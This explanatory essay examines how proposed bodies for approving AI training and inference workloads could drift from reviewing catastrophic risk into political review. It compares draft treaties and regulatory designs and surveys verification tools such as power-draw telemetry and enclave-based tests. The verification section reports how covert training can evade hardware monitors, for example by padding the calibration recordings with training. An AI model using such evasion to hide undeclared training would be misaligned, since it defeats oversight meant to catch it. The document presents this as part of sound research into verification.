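# Mission creep in the approval of AI workloads, from safety review to political review

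## What would a body that approves AI workloads do, and what counts as mission creep?

Workload approval is a proposed method of governing advanced AI. A workload is a computing job that runs on AI chips, such as training a new model or running a finished one. Under these proposals, anyone planning a large workload would first need the consent of an outside body, the approval authority, which would refuse only on grounds of catastrophic risk. Mission creep is the growth of a body's activity beyond the purpose for which it received its power, without an open decision to enlarge that purpose. For example, an approval authority might begin by judging whether projects could kill millions of people and, some years later, be judging whether they are decent, useful or politically acceptable.

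No international body approves AI workloads. The United Nations has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments talk, and a scientific panel, which supplies evidence. On 24 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking the Security Council to work toward a framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a summit in Barbados the day before proposed pooling AI chips regionally. Their aim was to give poorer countries access to computing power, and they did not propose vetting what runs on the chips. Because no approval authority has a track record, the only evidence on whether one would drift beyond its mandate comes from draft texts and comparisons with older institutions.

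### Chips, training and thresholds

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. To train a model, the developer feeds it huge quantities of text, images or other data, and repeatedly measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Using the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Training and inference both consist mostly of simple arithmetic that can be done in parallel, so developers rely on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), compiled by a US congressional commission, defines a GPU as a chip that performs many calculations at the same time.

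Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The usual yardstick is the Nvidia H100, a chip that performs about 10¹⁵ of them per second, and "H100-equivalent" means any hardware of that speed. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays an estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. One H100 at full speed would need about 3,200 years for a run of that size, so developers use many thousands of chips at once.

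A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would require approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. This is strict, since about 30 models had already passed 10²⁵ by 2025, according to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. In *How to not build AGI* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a hard cap of 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's limit. Both proposals use computation as a rough proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training.

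Computation also appeals to regulators because it needs hardware. People can copy software for free and send it across borders in seconds, whereas AI chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make. Aguirre compares them to enriched uranium. Most are designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. But inspectors can't check what a chip is doing if they don't know where it is, and the security features in today's chips are too weak for reliable remote checks. This is the reason for declared facilities, which are data centres that their owners have registered with the authority and opened to monitoring. The owners could keep their data centres, and large ones could stay where they are.

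The MIRI draft would bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, into such facilities. The limit is based on how long a cluster that size would need to run. Sixteen H100s, at half their top speed and in a low-precision number format, take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore pass the approval threshold without permission, but would find it impractical to reach the prohibited range.

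### One application, from declaration to monitoring

A hypothetical publishing house in a border province wants to train a language model in the regional language. It plans to use its own archive and a large collection of web text, and it expects to need 10²³ FLOP. With the assumptions above, training would take 18 days on 64 H100s. The training run falls between the two thresholds, so it needs approval. The steps below follow the MIRI draft, the most complete text available.

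Before the run starts, the publisher submits a declaration that includes the training code, the training data and an estimate of the computation. The authority's staff may read the data under supervision, and a log records who looked at what. Aguirre thinks that oversight of his compute caps could require much less disclosure, using only telemetry (automatic readings from the hardware) and no direct access to data or models. Officials who saw only those readings would have no basis for objecting to the contents of the publisher's archive.

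Inspection comes next. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides it into four checks: whether the applicant did what it declared, whether the declared work complies with the rules, whether the registered chips are doing anything else, and whether there are unregistered chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes some of the tools. Inspectors could re-run part of the declared job in a data centre that all sides trust. They could also limit the bandwidth between a group of chips and the outside world, leaving enough to send text to users but too little for the chips to join a larger training run elsewhere.

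Under the MIRI draft, inspectors representing the United States and China, both physically present at the facility, must approve in writing before training begins. Either may withhold approval or require changes. Once training starts, the authority may watch the run, ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour.

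Almost none of this verification infrastructure is specific to preventing catastrophe. Once inspectors can establish which model, data and code a facility used, they can test them for whatever the rules require. Baker and colleagues write that the testing infrastructure "could be rule-agnostic". The rules they think states might want to verify include sharing models with other countries and promoting norms such as truthfulness and individual rights. They also warn that verification without restraint could centralize information and power. If the equipment can check compliance with any rule, the authority has to be limited by restricting the grounds on which it may refuse a workload.

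### Catastrophic risk and four directions of drift

Catastrophic-risk criteria are grounds for refusal limited to very large harms, such as mass death or the loss of human control over AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists risks that can be used to test this definition. Biological and chemical weapons clearly qualify, as does loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. A cyberattack would qualify if it were severe enough. The report also lists job losses, weaker critical thinking and the loneliness of some heavy users of AI companions, which would not qualify. These may be serious harms, and governments may want to address them by other means, but an authority with this mandate was not given its power to prevent them.

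Political review, by contrast, means judging a project by its content, purpose, ideology, sponsor or economic desirability, apart from its catastrophic risk. Suppose the inspectors have found nothing alarming in the publisher's application. The model is modest, the methods are familiar, the data contain nothing useful to a weapon-maker and the facility is secure. The authority could still turn it down in at least four ways, all of them invented here:

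- **Content.** The archive includes eyewitness accounts of a massacre that a member government denies, and the reviewers object to the material.
- **Purpose.** The publisher means to sell the model to political campaigns, and the reviewers think that AI should not write election leaflets.
- **Ideology.** The publisher has trained the model to argue for the province's independence, and the reviewers reject the cause.
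- **Economic desirability.** Two other models already serve the language, and a third would put the province's translators out of work.

The categories partly overlap. A reviewer who dislikes separatists could object to the archive or to the model's opinions for the same reason. Some questions about content or purpose are also not political. Baker and colleagues give the example of an applicant who honestly declares training data containing prohibited biological sequences. An authority that ignored such data would be failing at its job. An objection to content counts as mission creep when it would still apply if there were no catastrophic risk.

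### A test for mission creep

Sarah Babb, a sociologist, and Ariel Buira, of the secretariat of the G24 group of developing countries, studied the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. In *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective* (2004), they define mission creep as the "systematic shifting of organizational activities away from original mandates". One strange refusal doesn't establish a systematic shift, since it could be a mistake. To judge a suspicious decision, or preferably several, a reader can ask what ground the reviewers used, who authorized them to use it, and whether they would have approved the same project from another sponsor.

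A decision should be classified by the reason behind it, even if the letter states a different one, because "safety" can cover nearly anything. Reviewers who rely on catastrophic risk should be able to name the harm and explain how this particular workload could lead to it. If they tell the publisher that its model "threatens stability", and nobody can explain how that would lead to mass death or to people losing control of AI, they are relying on some other reason. Approvals need the same scrutiny as refusals, because an authority that approves a workload on condition that the massacre accounts are removed from the archive is also judging content.

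The ground is authorized if a clause in the founding text provides for it, or if the member governments openly adopted an amendment that does. Often there is only a habit among staff. The IMF's founding articles of 1944 did not provide for attaching policy conditions to loans. The Fund developed the practice during the 1950s, and according to Babb and Buira, it gained a legal basis only through an amendment in 1969. They use the term "mission push" for growth driven by a powerful member, as they think the US Treasury drove it at the IMF in later years. The distinction helps explain why a body's role grew, but it doesn't excuse the growth, because pressure from a finance ministry isn't an open decision by the member governments either.

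The sponsor question is a thought experiment, or occasionally a real comparison, in which a national broadcaster submits the publisher's application with the same code, data, chips and security. If reviewers approve the broadcaster after refusing the publisher, they were judging the applicant. But a sponsor's identity can affect catastrophic risk, because a company that has twice let thieves copy its models is a greater risk than one that hasn't. The comparison is therefore fair only if the second sponsor is equally able to guard the model and no more likely to misuse it. Even an authority that treats all sponsors equally can exceed its mandate, for example by refusing every model likely to destroy jobs.

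People use "mission creep" loosely, and the same questions help to separate it from three other things.

One is an enlargement of the authority's mandate that governments decide openly. Suppose the member governments meet, argue in public and amend the charter so that the authority must also weigh job losses. The authority then refuses the publisher on economic grounds, as in the invented refusal above, but anyone can find out who added those grounds and when. Someone who thinks the amendment is foolish has a complaint against the governments that passed it, since the authority is following its charter.

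Adaptation to a new danger is harder to distinguish from mission creep, because from outside both look like growth. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After four years, the reduction would be a factor of 81, so a run of about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP could produce what takes 10²⁴ today. An authority that lowered its thresholds in response would review far more projects but ask the same question about each. This is not mission creep if the charter lets the authority change its thresholds. Dangers that the founders never listed are more difficult to judge. Reviewers should still have to identify a very large harm and explain how it could come about, but honest people will disagree about how speculative that explanation is allowed to be.

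Abuse of an unchanged power is different from mission creep. An inspector who delays the publisher's run so that a firm back home can catch up, or who smuggles out a copy of the publisher's code, is corruptly using access that the job always carried. Comparing how sponsors are treated will often expose the favouritism, and dismissal or an appeal may remedy it. With mission creep, there is usually no such culprit. The officials may be sincere and may be following their office's guidance to the letter, but the guidance has changed. Abuse can turn into mission creep, though, if colleagues copy a pretext until it becomes the normal way of handling a certain kind of applicant.

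Outsiders can rarely tell from a single refusal letter which of these has happened. They would have to see the reasons for many decisions, including approvals, because they need a comparable approved project to judge how another sponsor would have fared.

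## How much discretion do current proposals give the reviewers?

Under the MIRI draft, the US and Chinese inspectors must put an approval in writing, but Article IV lets either of them "withhold approval or require modifications". No clause obliges them to give reasons or to answer by a certain date, so the publisher might never receive a refusal letter. Scher and colleagues offer their text as an example for governments to negotiate over, so its wording is far from final. It is still detailed enough that we can read it as a charter and check how much discretion (room to choose among outcomes) each clause gives the officials.

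### Grounds for refusing a training run

The draft would create an Executive Council to set policy and a Coalition Technical Body to do the daily work. The Council's only initial members would be the United States and China. It would appoint the Technical Body's Director-General for a four-year term and could recall them. Governments would report planned runs to the Technical Body before the inspectors decide.

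Article IV mentions two possible grounds for refusing an application. The Technical Body may deny a run if its staff don't get sufficient access to the training data, and the inspectors must check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. These aren't enumerated criteria, meaning the only grounds on which a decision may rest, because nothing stops an inspector from refusing for another reason. Even if the publisher has disclosed everything and uses only listed techniques, an inspector whose government denies the massacre could withhold approval, or demand the removal of the eyewitness accounts as a "modification", without breaking any rule in Article IV.

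The publisher's government could answer that the inspectors hold their power only for the purpose set out in Article I, which is to prevent artificial superintelligence. Article II defines this as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That criterion covers only catastrophic risk, and eyewitness testimony has no bearing on it. The argument is good, but only governments can raise disputes under Article XI, so the publisher depends on its own government to take up the case. The Executive Council then hears the dispute, and since it acts by consensus, the government that sent the inspector could block a finding against itself.

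Scher and colleagues were much more careful about military force. Article XII allows governments to take "Protective Actions" against anyone building superintelligence, up to and including destroying AI hardware, but forbids using these as a pretext for regime change, seizing territory or extracting resources. A government that acts must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the Council reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. The draft therefore contains an exclusion clause (a provision naming considerations that may not count) and a duty to give reasons, but neither applies to the approval of workloads, a power that officials would use far more often.

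Negotiators could fix this in an annex. But Scher and colleagues say so when they leave a detail of Article IV to an annex, and they do this only for the monitoring of runs already under way.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of its wording with the MIRI draft but would leave applicants less exposed to a single hostile inspector. It has no whitelist and doesn't give national inspectors the power to refuse a run. An international agency decides, and the run is approved if the agency hasn't responded after 30 days. The agency can extend that period repeatedly by giving notice, though governments may appeal against excessive delay. The agency also keeps what it learns about a declared run confidential unless it finds a violation, whereas the MIRI draft's Technical Body must pass everything it receives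 to Washington and Beijing. The two texts hardly differ on grounds for refusal. The companion draft mentions only inadequate access to data but, like the MIRI draft, doesn't exclude other grounds.

### Clauses that let the rules grow

Some of the discretion in the MIRI draft is over the rules themselves. For runs above 10²² FLOP, a technique is forbidden until the Technical Body adds it to the whitelist. Scher and colleagues propose this because they also want to stop research into better training methods, and an unfamiliar method in someone's code would be evidence of such research. But the draft contains no test for adding or removing a technique. If officials never list a method that helps with sparsely documented languages, publishers who need it have to do without. A whitelist is poorly suited to judging ideology, since a separatist and a national broadcaster can use the same techniques.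 It would work better for economic favouritism, where one firm relies on a method that its competitors don't use.

Article IV also allows exemptions, and an authority can judge a project's purpose when it decides whom to exempt. The Technical Body may exempt medical technology, driverless cars, tests of AI safety and anything else "deemed safe by the Director-General", unless a Council member vetoes the exemption. An exemption can permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is otherwise forbidden, or create a presumption of approval for smaller runs. Most of the named categories are uses. Use may be soundly linked to danger, because a model that only reads X-rays is unlikely to take over the world, but the draft leaves the Director-General to make that link. It also doesn't specify what an activity has to be safe from. A Director-General could take "safe" to mean unlikely to lead to superintelligence,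 harmless to children, or good for public order. In the companion draft, an exemption also needs the approval of two thirds of a 15-member council.

The definitions can also change. Article II describes dangerous AI activities as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating superintelligence, but says the Technical Body's work may elaborate and modify their scope. Under Article VIII, a Research Controls division sorts restricted research into a banned category and a controlled category, and scientists may pursue controlled research under monitoring. Every member government has a representative in this division. The division may change the definition of restricted research in response to "changing conditions" or at the request of a researcher, an organisation or a member government. The article gives no standard for judging such requests, so a government could use one to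 try to stop a line of research for its own reasons.

Article XIV lets the Technical Body adjust the definitions and methods for a list of articles, but reserves changes in the purpose of those articles to the Executive Council. Article VIII, which contains the research restrictions, isn't on the list. Read literally, Article XIV therefore protects the purpose of the training limits in this way but not the purpose of the research restrictions. The omission is probably a mistake, because Article VIII refers back to the ordinary procedure for changes, and the companion draft includes Article VIII in the equivalent list in its own Article III, but officials who wanted a wider definition could still exploit it.

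In an emergency, the Director-General can act alone to change the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. He or she may do so immediately if inaction would pose "a security risk", and the draft doesn't tie that phrase to superintelligence. The changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them, but even a month-long change could matter. If the approval threshold were set at 10²¹ FLOP, for example, a job that takes 16 H100s less than a day would need two governments' consent.

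Inference doesn't require prior approval, but under Article VII the operators of declared facilities may have to declare their workloads, and the Technical Body chooses how to verify them. It can restrict the speed of chips and the connections between them. If it decides that its methods don't provide sufficient assurance, the owner must switch the hardware off. The stated aim is only to make sure that nobody uses the chips for prohibited activities, but these powers are broad, and the officials decide how much assurance is sufficient.

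A less conspicuous clause in Article VI comes closest to inviting economic judgement. It allows the Executive Council to cap the world's annual production of AI chips, while leaving room for replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". The draft doesn't define an approved application or specify who would approve it. Somebody would have to decide whether drug discovery, translation or advertising should get the extra chips, and comparing their catastrophic risks might not be enough to decide.

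Finally, the Council can amend the charter. Under Article XIV it must send every member an explanation of a proposed amendment, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the Council members agree. The other governments may make recommendations, which the Council needn't adopt, and may attend a review conference every three years. The United States and China could therefore add social stability to the authority's purposes, and every other member would be bound by the change without having voted on it. This wouldn't quite be mission creep, since the two governments would have decided openly, but it would involve much less consent than an amendment by the whole membership. The agreement has no end date, and leaving is hard because a country that withdraws must give a year's notice and remove or permanently disable its monitored chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

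The commentary around the draft contains another hint of wider purposes. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might refuse to lift the halt until they had dealt with problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. They also point out that a halt would help against mass unemployment, so people who aren't concerned about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals may still support it. None of this gives an inspector grounds to refuse the publisher, but a government that joined for the sake of jobs could want the authority to protect them from the start.

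### Limits that the draft does contain

The firmest limit on the reviewers' discretion is numerical. Anyone may train a model using less than 10²² FLOP without oversight or approval from the Technical Body, and an inspector who dislikes the project has no room to interpret that number. The publisher could also download an existing model and continue training it on the archive, which the draft treats as a separate run with its own count. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each word fragment, so a model with 70 billion weights could process about 24 billion fragments, the length of well over 100,000 books, before reaching 10²² FLOP. As long as the threshold stays where it is, a political reviewer would have trouble interfering with most small projects of this kind.

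Article VIII comes closest to a charter limit, a provision that confines a body's purposes or powers. It restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. Its examples are better ways of training general-purpose systems, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, and advances in making or designing AI chips. The list is open-ended, but the condition before it still limits what officials can restrict. An official who wanted to ban research on persuasive chatbots would have to show that it improved AI's general abilities or helped people evade verification. The article also permits and encourages research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis and climate modelling, but this protection doesn't extend to training runs. A hospital could study tumour detection freely but would still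 need both inspectors' consent to train a large model for it, unless it obtained a carve-out.

Either Council member can block a decision of the Technical Body, and amendments need the consent of both. The United States and China disagree about so much, especially political speech, that neither could easily write its own preferences into the rules. But the veto protects applicants much less than it protects the rules, because both governments must consent to a run and either can refuse it. If American inspectors began turning down models from groups they considered extremist, China couldn't overrule them. It could retaliate by refusing something else, or the two could quietly tolerate each other's refusals. An applicant in a third country would then need a project that offended neither government, which is a harder standard than either would have set alone.

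### The drafters' answer to the charge of authoritarianism

The worry that control over chips could become political control predates the draft. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) warned in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that poorly scoped controls could centralize power. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues added in a summary of that report, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, that such controls could entrench authoritarian regimes.

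Scher and colleagues concede that their plan opens some paths to authoritarian abuse by centralizing chips, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. They defend it mostly by comparing it with a future without an agreement, in which they expect a private company, perhaps with government partners, to build superintelligence under minimal public oversight. That would leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They argue that a halt would give the world time to set up better institutions. Where the agreement expands a government's power at home, they suggest multilateral controls, "narrow scoping of authority" and transparency as safeguards.

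Someone who accepts all of this has a reason to prefer the agreement to no agreement, but it doesn't follow that the inspectors need an open-ended power of refusal, since governments could adopt the same halt with a closed list of grounds. The articles also apply the suggested safeguards unevenly. The veto provides multilateral control, but the scope is narrow only for research and military action, not for workload approval. Transparency is also limited. Article XIII lets the Director-General publish detailed information from model tests where this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, but nobody has to publish approvals or refusals, so an outsider would have no decisions to compare when trying to learn whether a broadcaster would have got the publisher's permit.

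A better argument for discretion is that the danger may come from somewhere the drafters didn't think of. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defend strict limits in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. They argue that if the limit is too low, a few people can't pursue interesting projects, but if it is too high, everyone dies. If they are right, an inspector who finds something strange in the training code should be able to refuse the run without citing a specific rule. But this argument supports discretion only where the danger is uncertain. Refusing a run because of a massacre archive doesn't protect anyone from superintelligence, so a charter could forbid that refusal without giving up anything the drafters care about. It would be difficult, though, to write a ground for refusal that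 covers unforeseen dangers but that officials couldn't stretch to cover the archive as well.

### Other designs

Some proposals would put a project's purpose in front of the reviewer from the beginning. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from an advocacy group, describes a US agency with three kinds of licence:

- A developer needs a training licence for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and must submit plans for managing the risks of the model's intended use.
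- A cloud provider or data centre needs a compute licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 100 H100s, and must track its hardware and identify its customers.
- A company that builds an application on a licensed model needs an application licence, for which it must declare the purpose and the economic sector.

ControlAI proposes the application licence to stop anyone from building a dangerous general-purpose model while seeking approval for one narrow use. The licence would also give the agency a record of what each applicant intends to do. The publisher's own training run, at 10²³ FLOP, would be too small to need permission. But if the publisher built its service for political campaigns on another company's licensed model, it would have to declare that purpose to commissioners nominated by the President. ControlAI addresses some of the danger with staggered terms, Senate confirmation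 and a rule that neither party may hold more than half the seats plus one.

It also proposes automatic approval for applications that are substantially similar to licensed ones and add no significant capabilities. This is a useful protection. If the agency had already licensed a broadcaster's campaign service, the publisher would have something close to a right to the same treatment, although officials would still decide what counts as similar.

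The agency could act on such wide grounds that much of what would be mission creep in an authority limited to catastrophic risk would fall within its mandate. It would license developers to ensure that their models "do not pose risks to the American public or national security", with no requirement that the risks be catastrophic, and it would set standards for product safety and reliability. One of its prohibitions covers AI systems that access outside networks, even with authorization, if the regulator deems the scope of that access unsafe. An AI Security Board would define the thresholds and could order the shutdown of dangerous models or applications.

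Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on the intergovernmental satellite consortium Intelsat. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Member countries would need the organisation's approval for any other training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, and the organisation could move that threshold. Members must also accept oversight to verify that they aren't giving the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. That condition is admirably specific, but members would still need the approval, and the draft treaty contains no grounds on which the organisation must grant or refuse it.

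Officials looking for grounds would probably turn to the treaty's purpose, which is "safe, secure and beneficial AGI". Forethought explains "safe" in terms of avoiding loss of control of AI and not helping people build weapons. "Beneficial" includes helping people live happier and more flourishing lives, and almost any political disagreement could fit under that heading. The purpose strictly covers only what the organisation itself builds, so applying it to outside projects would be a stretch, but officials could easily do it.

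The voting rules in Forethought's proposal would make mission creep easier. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or amending the treaty, need two thirds of the votes. Approving an outside run isn't among them, so a simple majority would be enough, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. The organisation would also be judging its own competitors, and its members would share its profits. Forethought wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly, mainly so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. Refusing a competitor would therefore serve both the members' finances and the project's safety plan, and it would be very hard to tell which had motivated the official who refused. The note warns that its specifics are almost certainly wrong.

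| Proposal | Who decides | On what grounds | Who can change the grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | US and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse | Poor access to data or unlisted techniques, with no bar on other grounds | The Technical Body, subject to either government's veto, or both governments by amendment |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | An international agency, with approval by default after 30 days unless it extends the period | Poor access to data, with no bar on other grounds | The agency's head for 30 days, and after that a majority of a 15-member council |
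| ControlAI | A US regulator under a bipartisan commission | Risks to the public or national security, with purpose and sector declared for applications | The AI Security Board for thresholds and capabilities, and Congress for the statute |
| Forethought | Member governments by majority, with 52% of votes held by the United States | Oversight against automating AI research, plus an approval with no stated grounds | The same majority for the threshold, and two thirds of votes for the treaty |

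Other proposals are less detailed but leave reviewers similar room for discretion. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing global AI governance* recommends that the G7 countries back an international institution for computing power, which might grow to manage access to it. Its reviewers would keep out malicious actors and those with unsafe practices. Whether a practice is unsafe is at least partly a technical question, but governments routinely describe their opponents as malicious. The campaign group PauseAI would allow a model to be deployed only if it had no dangerous capabilities, and expects the list of these capabilities to change over time. It also wants to ban training on copyrighted material, partly to slow growing inequality. If a coalition with aims like these brought about an approval authority, some of its supporters would ask the authority to consider more than catastrophic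 risks.

Rules can limit AI workloads without giving reviewers discretion over individual projects. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, relies mainly on a flat ban above a certain amount of computation. To enforce such a ban, officials measure how much computation a run uses and have no need to read the archive. The drawback is that the ban stops a harmless medical model along with a dangerous one, and pressure to allow the medical model leads to exemptions.

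*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes leaving approvals to national regulators, with an international agency to certify each country's system and a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without a certificate. The agency would never see the publisher's application. The publisher's own government would decide on it, even if that is the government the publisher wants independence from. The agency would also need its own criteria for deciding whether that government's regulator deserved a certificate.

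## Can catastrophic risk be judged without judging content and purpose?

Reviewers can judge some catastrophic risks without judging content or purpose. To assess the risk that people will lose control of a powerful general-purpose system, they can learn a good deal from the size of the training run, the training method and tests of the model's abilities. None of this requires an opinion about anyone's cause. Weapons risks are harder to judge this way, because nobody can tell whether a protein model is dangerous without asking which proteins it can design. A charter that barred reviewers from examining content would stop them from catching some of the deadliest projects. But any review of content or purpose also gives a political reviewer something to object to.

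### Five kinds of evidence

Some kinds of evidence reveal much more than others about a project's subject and sponsor. From least to most revealing, they are the amount of computation, the training method, the model's measured abilities, the training data, and the declared purpose or customer.

Inspectors may soon be able to check the amount of computation from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of one Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100, while it ran 17 language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, got similar results from readings that chips already produce. Inspectors who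 know what each chip was doing can add up the hours not accounted for and check whether a forbidden run would fit into them. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a method that reveals even less. Kimpson recorded the current an H200 drew during its declared work, then had a monitor flag anything that looked different. It caught all 188 stretches of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was also in alarm almost constantly when the chip did ordinary computing unrelated to AI. An inspector could therefore catch a false declaration without learning what is in the publisher's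 archive.

The technology for detecting covert training is still fragile. Kimpson reports that one disguise cut the detection rate to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. In Kimpson's own experiment, which used only a single chip and a small model, adding a minute and a half of training to 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of covert training. Even a perfect meter couldn't distinguish a model trained on data about nerve agents from an equally large one trained on harmless text.

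Inspectors can learn somewhat more from the training code. It can show that a developer is rewarding a model for completing long tasks on its own, or using an unpublished algorithm that gets more ability out of the same computation, and both are relevant to loss of control. To check that the declared code is what ran, inspectors could rely on a tamper-resistant processor beside each chip that compares the chip's memory with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. But inspectors can learn little from code about what a model will know, because the same program can train a model on recipes or on virology.

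Drafters also have to define "method" carefully. The companion draft to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes data curation, or choosing and preparing training data, among the "methods used to create frontier models". An official with authority over methods defined this way could ask the publisher why it had included the massacre testimony.

### Tests that disclose only a yes or no

Testing what a model can do comes closest to measuring the danger itself, and in principle the reviewer could receive only a yes or a no. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this would work with a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave also issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. In the textbook example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer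 without disclosing their bank balances. Both check that the enclave is running the agreed program and enter their figures. The enclave gives the answer, deletes everything and shuts down. An authority could use the same method to learn whether a model scores above a fixed mark on a test of weapons knowledge, without its staff ever reading the model's answers.

Trask and colleagues piloted the enclave with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model, and unpublished questions from a safety test called AILuminate. The setup was meant to hide the questions from Google and the model's weights from the testers. But staff at AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, decrypted and judged the model's answers, so the setup disclosed much more than a yes or no. The questions covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, and also hate speech and self-harm. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute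 used its own secret questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

An enclave protects a test whatever its subject. The secrecy that stops developers from training their models to pass also stops an applicant from seeing whether the questions concern nerve agents or insults to a head of state. *Attestable Audits* (2025) offers a partial remedy, a design that ties each result to an approved version of the test and makes the test's digital fingerprint public. Outsiders could then confirm that the publisher and the national broadcaster had faced the same test, although they still wouldn't know what was in it.

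The technical methods also have gaps. In the pilot, some of Google's code was proprietary, so the other side couldn't inspect all of it, and Google's own service verified the enclave. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and that the science of testing models is at an early stage. Inspectors also can't test a model that hasn't been trained. If they must decide before training begins, they can test an earlier model from the same developer, or approve the start of the run and test the checkpoints.

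Training data can sometimes reveal a danger before there is a model to test, for example if they include the genomes of dangerous viruses. But they are a poor guide to danger that arises from combining harmless facts, and someone can later fine-tune the finished model on dangerous material that was left out. An applicant's politics are also easiest to see in its training data. A program in an enclave could search the publisher's files for a list of forbidden sequences and report only the matches, so officials would not have to read the testimony. However, the program would miss any dangerous material that was not on the list.

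The declared purpose or customer is the most revealing evidence and the easiest to fake. It may show reviewers that a buyer has a history of making weapons, but they can't tell from it whether the applicant is lying, and it doesn't bind anyone who later obtains a copy of the model. The companion draft to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* removes the need to investigate motives when a developer breaks the training limits without authorization, because it assumes the developer aimed to create superintelligence. This assumption doesn't help reviewers judge an honest application.

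### What the legal definitions let a reviewer consider

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires the largest of them to publish safety plans and all of them to report serious incidents. Nobody needs a permit under it, but an approval authority could borrow its definition of catastrophic risk. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

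- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human did it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude job losses that build up over years, and the list of causes excludes many other harms. If a sermon written by an AI system led to a riot in which 60 people died, the death toll would be high enough, but the model would have done none of the three things listed. California's focus is on catastrophe rather than bias, misinformation and privacy, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes. Developers must publish a model's intended uses, but the definition of risk doesn't depend on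 them.

Legislators can change a numerical threshold without adding new kinds of harm to the definition. An earlier version of SB 53, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, set the threshold at 100 people, and legislators halved it before the bill became law. The law also requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it doesn't require the same review for catastrophic risk.

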